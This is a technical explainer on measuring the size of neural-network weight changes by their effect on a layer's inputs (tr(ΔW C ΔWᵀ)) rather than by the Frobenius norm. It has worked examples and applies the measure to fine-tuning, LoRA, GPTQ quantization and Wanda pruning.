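# Activation-covariance-weighted measures of weight change in neural networks

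## Weight changes, layer inputs and the Frobenius norm

An activation-weighted measure of weight change shows how far a change to a neural network's weights moves a layer's output, averaged over the inputs the layer receives. People often train a language model further on new text, correct a fact in it, or shrink it to fit on a smaller machine. They usually report the size of such a change as its Frobenius norm, which depends only on the old and new weights. The activation-weighted measure also depends on the layer's inputs, and the two can give very different results.

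### Linear layers and what goes into them

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer has a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, and it maps an input vector x of n numbers to an output vector y = Wx of m numbers. Each column of W is multiplied by one coordinate of x, so if the third coordinate is zero, the third column has no effect on y.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each linear layer multiplies its weight matrix by one input vector per token. A layer's inputs are therefore a set of vectors, one for every token of every text. They come from the residual stream, a vector for each token that every block of layers takes as input and adds to.

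A block typically has seven linear layers. The query, key and value projections (q, k and v) begin the attention step, which passes information between tokens. All three take the same input, the residual-stream vector normalised to a standard scale, so Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) could collect one set of input statistics for all three in *Direction or Magnitude?*. The output projection takes the result of attention as its input. The gate and up projections begin the feed-forward step, also taking a normalised residual-stream vector as input, and the down projection ends it. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) writes the down projection's input as φ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x), where W_g and W_u are the gate and up matrices, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This vector need not resemble the input to q, even in the same block.

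Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured all seven kinds of matrix, for a total of 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, and 252 in Qwen3-8B.

### Where a weight change comes from

Write W for a layer's old matrix and W′ for its new one. The weight change is ΔW = W′ − W.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model further on new data and can change every entry of W slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A with R rows and B with R columns. The layer computes Wx + BAx, as Wen and colleagues write it, so ΔW is the product BA, whose rank is at most R. Model editing aims to change a single fact or behaviour; ROME does this by adding a rank-one matrix to one layer. Pruning sets some weights to zero, so ΔW equals −W at those positions. ΔW is zero elsewhere unless the method also adjusts the remaining weights.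 Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser grid to save memory. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as replacing W with an approximation Ŵ, which makes ΔW the rounding error.

The weight change should be calculated from the matrices the model actually ran with before and after the update. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares the update that LoRA training produced with the change that remained after the weights were converted back to the model's serving format. In a version with some layers in 4 bits, one whole group of those layers did not change at all, because the update was too small to move any weight to the next value the 4-bit format can represent.

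### The Frobenius norm and its uses

The Frobenius norm of a weight-change matrix ΔW is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, ‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²). This is the Euclidean length of the matrix when its entries are treated as a single vector. People often divide it by the norm of the original weights W, and *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) defines relative weight change this way, as ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F. A small value means that the weights have stayed close to where they started.

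The Frobenius norm is popular because it can be computed from two weight files, without any data. Its squares also add up across matrices, so one can calculate each part's share of a model's total change. In the 16-bit model of *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, the input projections of one layer type account for 52% of the change, the shared feed-forward layers for 43% and attention for 6%.

Researchers commonly use the Frobenius norm to compare checkpoints, the saved states of a model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions and finds relative changes below 0.05 in six of eight families. The value is 0.006 for Mistral-v0.3 and between 0.110 and 0.156 for the Llama-3.2 models, a gap the paper links to heavier reinforcement learning. Other studies rank the layers of one model. *A Layer-wise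 Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sums the squared change over each layer's four attention projections and takes the square root as the layer's "adaptation effort". The norm also appears in training, where a penalty proportional to ‖W − W₀‖_F² keeps a model close to its starting weights W₀.

The relative norm of a weight change can't establish how the change affects what a network does. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports relative changes under 0.02 in the early layers of a model of orbital motion and over 0.10 in the deep ones. It concludes that basic feature extraction is "largely intact" and that fine-tuning is overwriting the model's physics in the deeper layers. That may be correct, but it needs other evidence. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) is more careful. It uses the same norm to choose which components of a medical model to test, and bases its claims about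 behaviour on separate experiments.

Those experiments are necessary because weight changes with equal norms can have very different effects. Altaf added Gaussian noise to a model, scaled to the same Frobenius norm as a real post-training update, and accuracy on the GSM8K set of school maths problems fell from 60% to 5%. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), by contrast, updates restricted to random subsets of an adapter's parameters reached about the same norm as updates to carefully chosen subsets, but hardly changed the model's top 25 predicted tokens. The results don't conflict, since the two experiments used different models and kinds of change, but neither result could have been predicted from the norm.

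Part of the reason is how training changes weights. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, warn that using Euclidean distance between weights risks discarding the structure of the problem, since a weight matrix acts on vectors. In one step of gradient descent on one example, the weight change ΔW is a column vector times xᵀ, where x is the layer's input, so every row of ΔW is a multiple of xᵀ. No other change with the same Frobenius norm could move the layer's output further on that example. In a layer with 4,096 input coordinates, a random change of the same norm moves the output only 1/64 as far (in root mean square), because most of the random change is orthogonal to x.

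Yang and colleagues prefer the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. This norm measures how the matrix acts as an operator, but it considers all possible vectors, including ones the layer never receives. A better measure requires a description of the layer's inputs.

### The mean input and the second-moment matrix

Run some text through the model and record x at one layer for every token. Three averages over those tokens matter here.

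- The mean input is μ = E[x], where E stands for the average.
- The second-moment matrix is C = E[x xᵀ].
- The centred covariance is Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ], and so C = Σ + μμᵀ.

The product x xᵀ is an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. The diagonal of C therefore contains the mean square of each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries show which coordinates tend to be large together. Σ has the same layout but describes only the variation around the mean. The size of C depends on the width of the layer, not on the amount of text used to compute it.

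Papers differ in their notation and in whether they subtract the mean. Lifar and colleagues write Σ_X for E[XXᵀ] and call it a covariance matrix, although they don't subtract the mean. Wen and colleagues write Σ for the same uncentred matrix, while Kim subtracts the mean. The difference matters when a weight change adds the same vector to the output at every token, because the measured change is then zero with the centred matrix (Σ here) but not with the uncentred one (C).

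C also gives the strength of the inputs along directions that are not single coordinates. A direction is a vector u of length one, the component of x along it is uᵀx, and the mean square of that component, uᵀCu, is the energy of the inputs along u. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C only rescales, Cv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the energy along v. C has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues add up to the total energy, which is the mean squared length of x. Wen and colleagues explain that the R eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues capture the most energy that any R perpendicular directions can, whereas R directions picked at random capture a fraction R/n of the total on average.

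### How uneven real inputs are

In trained transformers, the n eigenvalues are far from equal. If they were equal, the mean squared effect of a weight change on the output would be ‖ΔW‖_F² times a constant, and the Frobenius norm would be a good measure.

In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) estimated the second-moment matrices of layer inputs in Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text. Some of these matrices were singular, meaning the inputs had no energy along at least one direction. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) treats strongly uneven inputs with a few dominant directions as the typical case for query and key projections. *PRAC* (2026) shows the same pattern in one layer of a small LLaMA model early in training, where a few directions hold most of the energy and a long, slowly falling tail holds the rest.

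Kim's survey is the broadest, covering the down-projection inputs of 58 models. Kim counts the principal directions (eigenvectors of Σ, largest eigenvalue first) needed to rebuild the input to an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Qwen2.5-3B needs about 61% of its directions on average, against 91% for the same architecture with random weights, so training produces much of the unevenness. A subspace with 61% of the directions is still large. When Kim allocates the same total number of directions by variance instead, they hold 98.3% of the variance, and the other 39% hold under 2%. A weight change spread evenly over all directions would have 39% of its squared Frobenius norm in those other directions, where the inputs barely vary.

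Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report much larger figures for the residual stream. They find that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle of ten models. The cause is massive activations, a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these occur mostly at a single token position. When Delisle and Tan leave out the first token of each text, the share drops from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They measure the stream before normalisation, so the 97% doesn't describe the input to any linear layer in Llama. Normalisation brings every token's vector to a similar scale, which keeps a single giant token from dominating the input to q, k and v as it dominates the stream.

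### Two changes with the same norm

For example, a layer with two input coordinates and one output might have C = diag(100, 1), the matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors lie along the two coordinate axes, and the inputs have an energy of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

The weight changes ΔW = (1, 0) and ΔW = (0, 1) both have Frobenius norm 1 and spectral norm 1. The first adds x₁ to the output and the second adds x₂. Their mean squared effects are the averages of x₁² and x₂², which are 100 and 1. Their activation-weighted norms, defined as the root mean squared length of ΔW x, are therefore 10 and 1.

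| ΔW | Frobenius norm | Mean squared effect on the output | Activation-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 25 | 5 |

In the last row, the change (0, 5) has five times the Frobenius norm of (1, 0) but half the activation-weighted norm, so ranking layers or checkpoints by the Frobenius norm could reverse their order.

In Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's theory of quantization, a scheme that rounds all weights equally finely, ignoring the eigenvalues of the layer's input covariance, wastes bits. The waste per weight is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, that is about 1.2 bits per weight, which is a lot when each weight may have only three or four bits in total.

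C can be the same whether an input is constant or varies across tokens. If x₁ is 10 at every token, the change (1, 0) adds a constant 10 to the output. If x₁ alternates between 10 and −10, the same change adds an amount that alternates too. Both cases can give C = diag(100, 1). C also depends on the data used to compute it. On other text the energies might be 1 and 100, and the first two rows of the table would trade places even if the weights were unchanged.

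Anyone who measures a weight change this way has to work out what they can learn from the activation-weighted number that they can't learn from the Frobenius norm, and how much of that depends on the data chosen.

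## Computing the size of a weight change on a layer's inputs

The activation-weighted norm is the root mean squared length of ΔW x. Computing it directly from this definition requires every input, but a little algebra replaces the inputs with the single matrix C.

### From an average over tokens to a trace

The squared length of a vector z equals the trace of z zᵀ, where the trace (tr) is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. With z = ΔW x, this gives

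‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW x xᵀ ΔWᵀ).

ΔW is the same for every token and the trace is linear, so averaging over tokens only replaces x xᵀ by its average, C:

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

The formula is exact for any distribution of inputs. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) use it in *QuIP* to quantize language models, rounding the weights in a way that keeps the trace small.

To see which parts of a change matter, write C in terms of its eigenvectors, C = Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Then

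tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σ λᵢ‖ΔW vᵢ‖².

The factor ‖ΔW vᵢ‖² measures how strongly the change acts on inputs along vᵢ, and λᵢ is the inputs' energy in that direction. The squared Frobenius norm is the same sum with every λᵢ set to 1.

With C = diag(100, 1) again, but two outputs and ΔW = diag(0.1, 1), the change adds 0.1x₁ to the first output and x₂ to the second. Along the first axis, ‖ΔW v₁‖² is 0.01 and the energy is 100, so their product is 1. Along the second, both factors are 1, so the product is also 1. The weighted sum is 2, and the activation-weighted norm is √2, or about 1.41. The squared Frobenius norm is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The entry 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the squared Frobenius norm but half of the effect on the output.

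If C is a multiple of the identity, C = cI, the sum becomes c‖ΔW‖_F² and the two norms differ only by the constant √c. For any other C, the smallest and largest eigenvalues give bounds:

λ_min‖ΔW‖_F² ≤ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) ≤ λ_max‖ΔW‖_F².

In the example, the bounds are 1.01 and 101, and the true value of 2 is close to the lower bound. A change reaches the upper bound only if all its rows lie along eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue.

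Real layers have bounds at least this loose. Chee and colleagues examined OPT models, an older family of open language models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In the vast majority of layers, fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest. The smallest eigenvalue in such a layer is at most 1% of the largest, so two weight changes with the same Frobenius norm can differ in activation-weighted norm by a factor of ten or more.

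### The procedure and its cost

The pseudocode below runs the old model so that the old and new weights are compared on the same inputs. ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices.

```
for each linear layer:
    C = 0, N = 0

for each batch of text:
    run the old model on the batch
    for each linear layer:
        X = the layer's inputs, one row per token
        C = C + XᵀX
        N = N + number of rows in X

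for each linear layer:
    C = C / N
    D = W_new − W_old
    change = sum of all entries of (D C) ⊙ D
    output = sum of all entries of (W_old C) ⊙ W_old
    report √change and √(change / output)
```

The sum over (D C) ⊙ D equals tr(D C Dᵀ), but it avoids building an m-by-m matrix only to read its diagonal.

Memory is the main constraint, because C has n² entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, C takes 67 MB for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 822 MB for one with 14,336, the two input widths in Llama-3-8B. Each block has seven linear layers but needs only four such matrices, because several of the layers share an input. The matrices for all 32 blocks take about 33 GB, so on a machine with little memory it makes sense to process a few blocks at a time.

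The measure takes little computation. Adding one token to C takes n² multiplications, as many as a square layer needs to process that token. Computing the trace takes about m·n² more for each weight change.

One can also skip C, multiply ΔW by every input and average the squared lengths of the results. This takes m·n multiplications per token, needs little memory and gives a separate number for each token. However, every new weight change requires another pass over the text, whereas a stored C can be reused for any number of checkpoints.

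For LoRA, where ΔW = BA, there is a shortcut:

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = tr(BᵀB · A C Aᵀ).

BᵀB and A C Aᵀ are both R-by-R matrices, so the trace can be computed without forming ΔW. C doesn't have to be formed either, because averaging z zᵀ over tokens, where z = Ax, gives A C Aᵀ directly. At rank 16 that average has 256 entries, compared with 16.8 million for C in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Most LoRA code also multiplies BA by a fixed scale s, in which case the trace must be multiplied by s².

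The entry 0.1 in the running example is by itself a rank-one change, with B = (1, 0)ᵀ and A = (0.1, 0). BᵀB is 1 and A C Aᵀ is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so their product is 1, which matches the contribution found above.

The separate sizes of A and B are a poor guide to the size of the change. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how replacing B by Bg⁻¹ and A by gA, for any invertible R-by-R matrix g, leaves the product BA the same. Making g large inflates A and shrinks B, but g cancels in the trace formula, so the measured size of the change stays the same.

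### Making layers comparable

An activation-weighted norm of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the layer's outputs were to begin with. Dividing by the root mean squared length of the old output, Wx, gives a relative output change:

√( tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) / tr(W C Wᵀ) ).

*Reuse or Relearn?* divides ‖ΔW‖_F by ‖W‖_F for the same reason, but this ratio can differ greatly from the relative output change. If the old weights in the example are the identity matrix, the relative Frobenius change is √(1.01/2), or 71%, while the relative output change is √(2/101), or 14%.

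The 14% figure also doesn't show how much the second output changed. The new weights are diag(1.1, 2), so the second output has doubled, but this barely affects the ratio because the first output is ten times larger. Similarly, the tokens with the largest outputs dominate a ratio of averages. In their experiments on hidden features, Yang and colleagues instead compute a ratio for each input and then average the ratios, which weights every input equally. However, an input whose old output is close to zero can then produce an enormous ratio.

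Layers also differ in their number of outputs, m, and a vector with more coordinates tends to have a greater length. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) divides the length of ΔW x by √m to get a typical change per output coordinate. The relative output change doesn't need this correction, because √m cancels in the ratio.

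### Single tokens and worst cases

Suppose x₁ is either 10 or −10 at every token. The entry 0.1 then changes the first output by 1 at each token. If x₁ is instead 100 at one token in a hundred and zero at the rest, C₁₁ is still 100 and the average squared change is the same, but the output changes by 10 at one token and not at all at the other 99. Someone who cares about rare failures should compute ‖ΔW x‖ for each token and report the median, a high percentile and the maximum alongside the mean.

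Even a shift that is uniform across tokens may matter more at some tokens than at others. Xu (2026) points out in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* that the unweighted average treats every token and output coordinate as equally important to the model's loss.

The spectral norm gives a worst-case bound, since ‖ΔW x‖ can't exceed the spectral norm times ‖x‖, but this bound is often a poor estimate of the actual change. In the example, the spectral norm is 1 and an input of (10, 1) has length 10.05, so the bound is 10.05, while the output actually moves by 1.41. To reach the bound, an input of that length would have to lie entirely along the second axis, where the real inputs have little energy.

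A less pessimistic variant uses the largest eigenvalue of ΔW C ΔWᵀ instead of its trace. This eigenvalue is the largest mean squared change along any one output direction. In the example, ΔW C ΔWᵀ is the identity matrix, so its largest eigenvalue is 1 and the effect is spread evenly over both outputs. If the largest eigenvalue were 2 and the trace were still 2, the whole effect would lie along one output direction. Both versions still average over tokens.

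### Rescaled inputs and folded gains

The same network can be stored with different weights. If we multiply a layer's inputs by an invertible matrix S and its weights by S⁻¹, so that x̃ = Sx and W̃ = WS⁻¹, the output stays the same because W̃x̃ = WS⁻¹Sx = Wx.

The activation-weighted norm is also as before. The old and new weights both get the factor S⁻¹, so the weight change becomes ΔW S⁻¹. The second-moment matrix becomes E[Sx xᵀSᵀ] = S C Sᵀ. Putting both into the trace formula gives

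tr(ΔW S⁻¹ · S C Sᵀ · S⁻ᵀ ΔWᵀ) = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

The Frobenius norm becomes ‖ΔW S⁻¹‖_F, which generally differs from ‖ΔW‖_F. With S = diag(0.1, 1), the example change becomes the identity matrix, and its squared Frobenius norm rises from 1.01 to 2. With S = diag(0.01, 1), it rises to 101. A suitable S can give this change any squared Frobenius norm above 1 without altering what the old or new layer computes.

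Setting S = diag(0.1, 1) also turns C into the identity, so the squared Frobenius norm, 2, equals the weighted value. S = C^(−1/2) does the same for any invertible C. The activation-weighted norm is therefore the Frobenius norm in coordinates where the inputs have equal energy in every direction.

Such rescaling is routine with normalisation gains. RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama and Qwen models, divides a token's residual-stream vector by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γⱼ. Since the next step is a linear layer, one can fold the gains into it by replacing W with W diag(γ) and setting the gains to 1. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) does this before shrinking a model's matrices, and *ConQuR* (2026) describes it as the usual practice before rotating activations for quantization. The documentation of TransformerLens,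 a library for studying the inside of language models, lists folding the gains among the default steps in the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module.

Two people comparing the same pair of checkpoints can therefore get different Frobenius norms if one uses the original files and the other loads them into TransformerLens. They get the same activation-weighted norm if each computes C from inputs that match the stored weights. For folded weights, those inputs are the normalised vectors before any gain is applied. If the inputs already include the gains, folded weights count them twice.

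The proof requires the same S for both checkpoints, but fine-tuning may change the gains as well as the weights. If it does, folding gives W_new diag(γ_new) − W_old diag(γ_old), which includes the effect of the new gains. Leaving the checkpoints unfolded gives the effect of the weights alone. Either can be sensible to measure, but the numbers won't match.

S may also be a rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that rotating the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, and undoing the rotation in the weights, doesn't change the output. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical test with a random rotation, in which the maximum deviation is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for RMSNorm and 0.92 for LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean. Rotations don't separate the two measures, because they also preserve the Frobenius norm. The measures disagree when S stretches some input directions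 more than others.

Before rounding, QuIP (Chee et al.) rescales the input channels to minimise tr(C)‖W‖_F², a product that predicts the rounding error after its random rotations. The rescaling can greatly reduce this product while leaving the exact quadratic form tr(W C Wᵀ) unchanged.

### Transformations of the output

The activation-weighted norm does not have the same invariance on the output side. If a layer's output is multiplied by an invertible matrix T and a later layer undoes it, the model computes the same function, but the weight change becomes TΔW. A rotation leaves the norm unchanged because it preserves lengths, but other choices of T generally change it. The table shows the example under one rescaling of each kind.

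| Version of the layer | C | ΔW | Squared Frobenius norm | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | diag(100, 1) | diag(0.1, 1) | 1.01 | 2 |
| Inputs multiplied by diag(0.1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs multiplied by diag(10, 1) | diag(100, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 2 | 101 |

Dividing by the size of the old output helps only when T scales every output by the same factor. For example, if T = diag(10, 1) and the old weights are the identity, applying T lowers the relative output change from 14% to 10%.

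Transformers allow several transformations of this kind:

- In the feed-forward step, one can multiply a row of the up projection by 10 and divide the matching column of the down projection by 10. The down projection's activation-weighted norm stays the same, since for that layer this is an input rescaling, but the up projection's changes. The gate projection usually doesn't allow this, because its output goes through a nonlinear function first. Li and colleagues prove that the activation function decides when scalings of this sort fold into the preceding weights.
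- In attention, a head's behaviour depends on the product of its value and output matrices, and many pairs have the same product. TransformerLens has an option, off by default, that rewrites the pair so that the output matrix is a rotation and the value matrix carries all the scale. It uses a singular value decomposition, whose vectors have arbitrary signs. If two nearly identical checkpoints come out with opposite signs, the value matrix will seem to have changed enormously.
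- In models with LayerNorm, both TransformerLens and SliceGPT subtract the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. LayerNorm would remove that mean anyway. The step shrinks the activation-weighted norm of any change that adds the same amount to every coordinate.

It is safest to compare two checkpoints in the form in which they were trained. For value and output matrices, one can measure the change in their product, which does not depend on how the product is split between the two matrices.

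### Why the Frobenius norm changes with width

Comparing models of different widths raises a related difficulty, which Yang and colleagues analysed with their spectral condition. They want the typical coordinate of a layer's output, and the amount training changes it, to stay about the same size as the network gets wider. To achieve this, the spectral norms of both W and ΔW should be proportional to √(m/n), so in a square layer neither norm should change with width.

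A matrix's stable rank is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, so the Frobenius norm can grow with width even when the spectral norm stays constant. A randomly initialised n-by-n matrix has a stable rank proportional to n, so its Frobenius norm grows like √n. Gradient updates have a low stable rank. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests it stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even with large batches. The update's Frobenius norm therefore hardly grows with width, and ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F falls like 1/√n. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 cuts the ratio to a quarter, although the layer's output changes as much at both widths.

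Yang and colleagues checked this on three-layer networks between 16 and 4,096 units wide, trained on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars. They used the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. As width grew, the relative changes in the hidden features and in the spectral norm stayed roughly constant, while the relative Frobenius change shrank. They argue that whether "the weights don't move" in wide networks depends on how one measures movement.

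Differences in width are a reason for caution when comparing relative changes across model sizes, but they can't explain every gap. The relative change in Mistral-v0.3 is about a twentieth of that in the Llama-3.2 models. Mistral's residual stream is at most twice as wide as theirs, so by this rule width would account for a factor of at most about 1.4.

Researchers who design training methods already check ΔW x directly. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) tests a new optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) by training a Llama-2-style model at five widths from 128 to 2,048 and comparing the root mean square of ΔW x, which should be the same at every width. The size of the weight change itself shrinks with width even when training works correctly, so according to the paper, a test based on that size would not show whether training is working.

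The 1/√n rule depends on low-rank updates, which some optimizers don't make. Muon turns each update into an orthogonal matrix, which has a spectral norm of 1 (*Extending μP*, 2026). All its singular values are 1, so at width 4,096 its Frobenius norm is 64. A rank-one gradient step with a Frobenius norm of 1 could move the output just as far on the example that produced it. Relative Frobenius changes from Muon are therefore not comparable to those from an optimizer that makes low-rank updates, even for models of the same size.

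The theory also assumes that updates stay aligned with the layer's inputs, which might fail over a long training run. Haas and colleagues tested this in transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters by dividing the size of ΔW x by the largest value the spectral norm allows. Alignment often declined during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. They also cite work showing that the spectral condition fails in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

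Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* that the original spectral condition applies only at a fixed depth. In a network with L residual blocks, each block's contribution to the change must shrink as 1/L, because the contributions add up along the residual stream. The same relative change in a given layer can therefore mean a larger total change in a deeper model. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) adds that the usual implementation gives the right spectral norms across widths but not necessarily throughout training.

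Yang and colleagues prove exact alignment only for the input that produced the gradient. This limitation matters when measuring a finished fine-tune, because on other text the same update may move the output much less than you would expect from its spectral norm.

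## Choosing between full, diagonal and inverse weighting: GPTQ, Wanda and ROME

The activation-weighted norm uses every entry of C, as GPTQ does when it quantizes a model. Wanda prunes a model using only the diagonal of C, which takes far less memory, and ROME edits facts in a model using the inverse, C⁻¹. All three methods use C to choose a weight change, and a weighting that works well for that can work badly for measuring a change that already exists.

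### The full matrix in GPTQ

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantizes a model one linear layer at a time. It fixes a grid of allowed values for each row of W, then searches for a matrix Ŵ on that grid that makes the squared difference between WX and ŴX small, where the columns of X are the layer's inputs on N tokens of sample text. With ΔW = Ŵ − W, the squared difference is N·tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), so GPTQ tries to minimise the activation-weighted norm of ΔW. This error is quadratic in the weights, and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) for each row is 2XXᵀ = 2NC.

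The simplest way to quantize is to round every weight to the nearest grid value. This keeps each entry as close as the grid allows to its old value, so it gives the smallest possible Frobenius norm of ΔW for that grid. GPTQ rounds one column at a time, and after each step it adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to offset the error. The adjustment comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993.

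For example, take a layer with two input coordinates and

C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Both coordinates have a mean square of 1, and they tend to be large together with the same sign. Suppose one row of W is (0.4, 0.4) and its weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding each to the nearest gives (0, 0). GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but it can then adjust the second weight to make up for most of the first weight's lost contribution. The best correction adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the second weight becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1.

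| Method | New row | ΔW | Squared Frobenius norm | tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | (0, 0) | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| GPTQ | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.088 |

GPTQ's change is larger, but its mean squared effect on the output is only about a seventh as large.

Frantar and colleagues found the same pattern in two models with about 175 billion parameters. They measured perplexity on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 1.

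| Model | Bits per weight | Original model | Nearest rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 4 | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| OPT-175B | 3 | 8.34 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | 4 | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 | 8.11 | 571 | 8.64 |

GPTQ and nearest rounding used the same grid, so in every layer GPTQ's change had a Frobenius norm at least as large as that of nearest rounding. Ranking the two 3-bit versions of OPT-175B by Frobenius norm would therefore have favored the nearest-rounding version, which no longer works. The difference in performance is sometimes small, though. On BLOOM at 4 bits, nearest rounding raises perplexity by only 0.26 points.

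These scores are out of date. OPT and BLOOM date from 2022, and *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gets better accuracy than the original GPTQ by keeping every weight inside the grid. The paper still describes GPTQ as very popular and explains why its greedy procedure works. The procedure is identical to Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a lattice point close to a given target, when it runs from the last column to the first. The lattice is the grid of allowed weights, in coordinates where ordinary distance equals the activation-weighted norm.

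In those coordinates, the weights that nearest rounding sends to one grid point fill a slanted parallelogram, which can have corners far from that point. For GPTQ they fill a rectangle, which gives a smaller worst-case error. With the C above and a grid step of 1, the largest value of tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) for one row is about 0.30 under GPTQ and 0.95 under nearest rounding, where it occurs when both weights are off by 0.5 in the same direction.

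People who have already quantized a model with GPTQ can reuse its Hessian as C if they divide it by 2N and check for damping. GPTQ adds 1% of the average diagonal entry to each diagonal entry because it inverts the Hessian, and small eigenvalues make the inverse unstable. This damping adds a multiple of ‖ΔW‖_F² to the measured value. For C = diag(100, 1), the added constant is 0.505, and the value for ΔW = (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.505. The relative error is largest when ΔW lies in directions where the inputs have little energy. Computing the trace doesn't require an inverse, so a measurement should leave the damping out.

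GPTQ also collects each block's inputs after quantizing the earlier blocks, so its C comes from a partly quantized model and won't exactly match a C collected from the old model.

### The diagonal in Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda. It gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖,

where ‖xⱼ‖² is the sum of the squares of input coordinate j over all N sample tokens. In each row, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and leaves the rest as they were.

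At a removed position, ΔWᵢⱼ = −Wᵢⱼ, and ‖xⱼ‖² is N·Cⱼⱼ. The squared scores of the removed weights therefore add up to N times

Σ Cⱼⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ² = tr(ΔW diag(C) ΔWᵀ),

which is the diagonal value of the change. It equals the full value tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) if every off-diagonal entry of C is zero. It is also exact when a method removes only one weight from each row, since there is then no second change in the row for the first to interact with.

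Magnitude pruning, the older approach, removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. At a given sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), it gives the smallest possible Frobenius norm of ΔW. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, WikiText perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning and to 7.26 with Wanda. For LLaMA-65B, it rose from 3.56 to 5.90 with magnitude pruning and to 4.57 with Wanda. These scores are historical too, as they come from the first two LLaMA generations.

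Only part of the gap comes from the score. Sun and colleagues apply magnitude pruning across a whole layer but Wanda within each row, so they also tested both scores with the same groupings on LLaMA-7B.

| Weights compared within | Magnitude | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| One row (one output) | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| One column (one input) | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The two scores rank weights within a column in the same order, because those weights all multiply the same input coordinate and so share the factor ‖xⱼ‖. In the other rows of the table, Wanda's score is far better, so the weighting helps. But pruning within columns instead of across the layer also lowers the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86, even though it removes more Frobenius norm. A likely reason is that every column then loses the same share of its weights, so a very active input with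 small weights can't lose nearly all of them.

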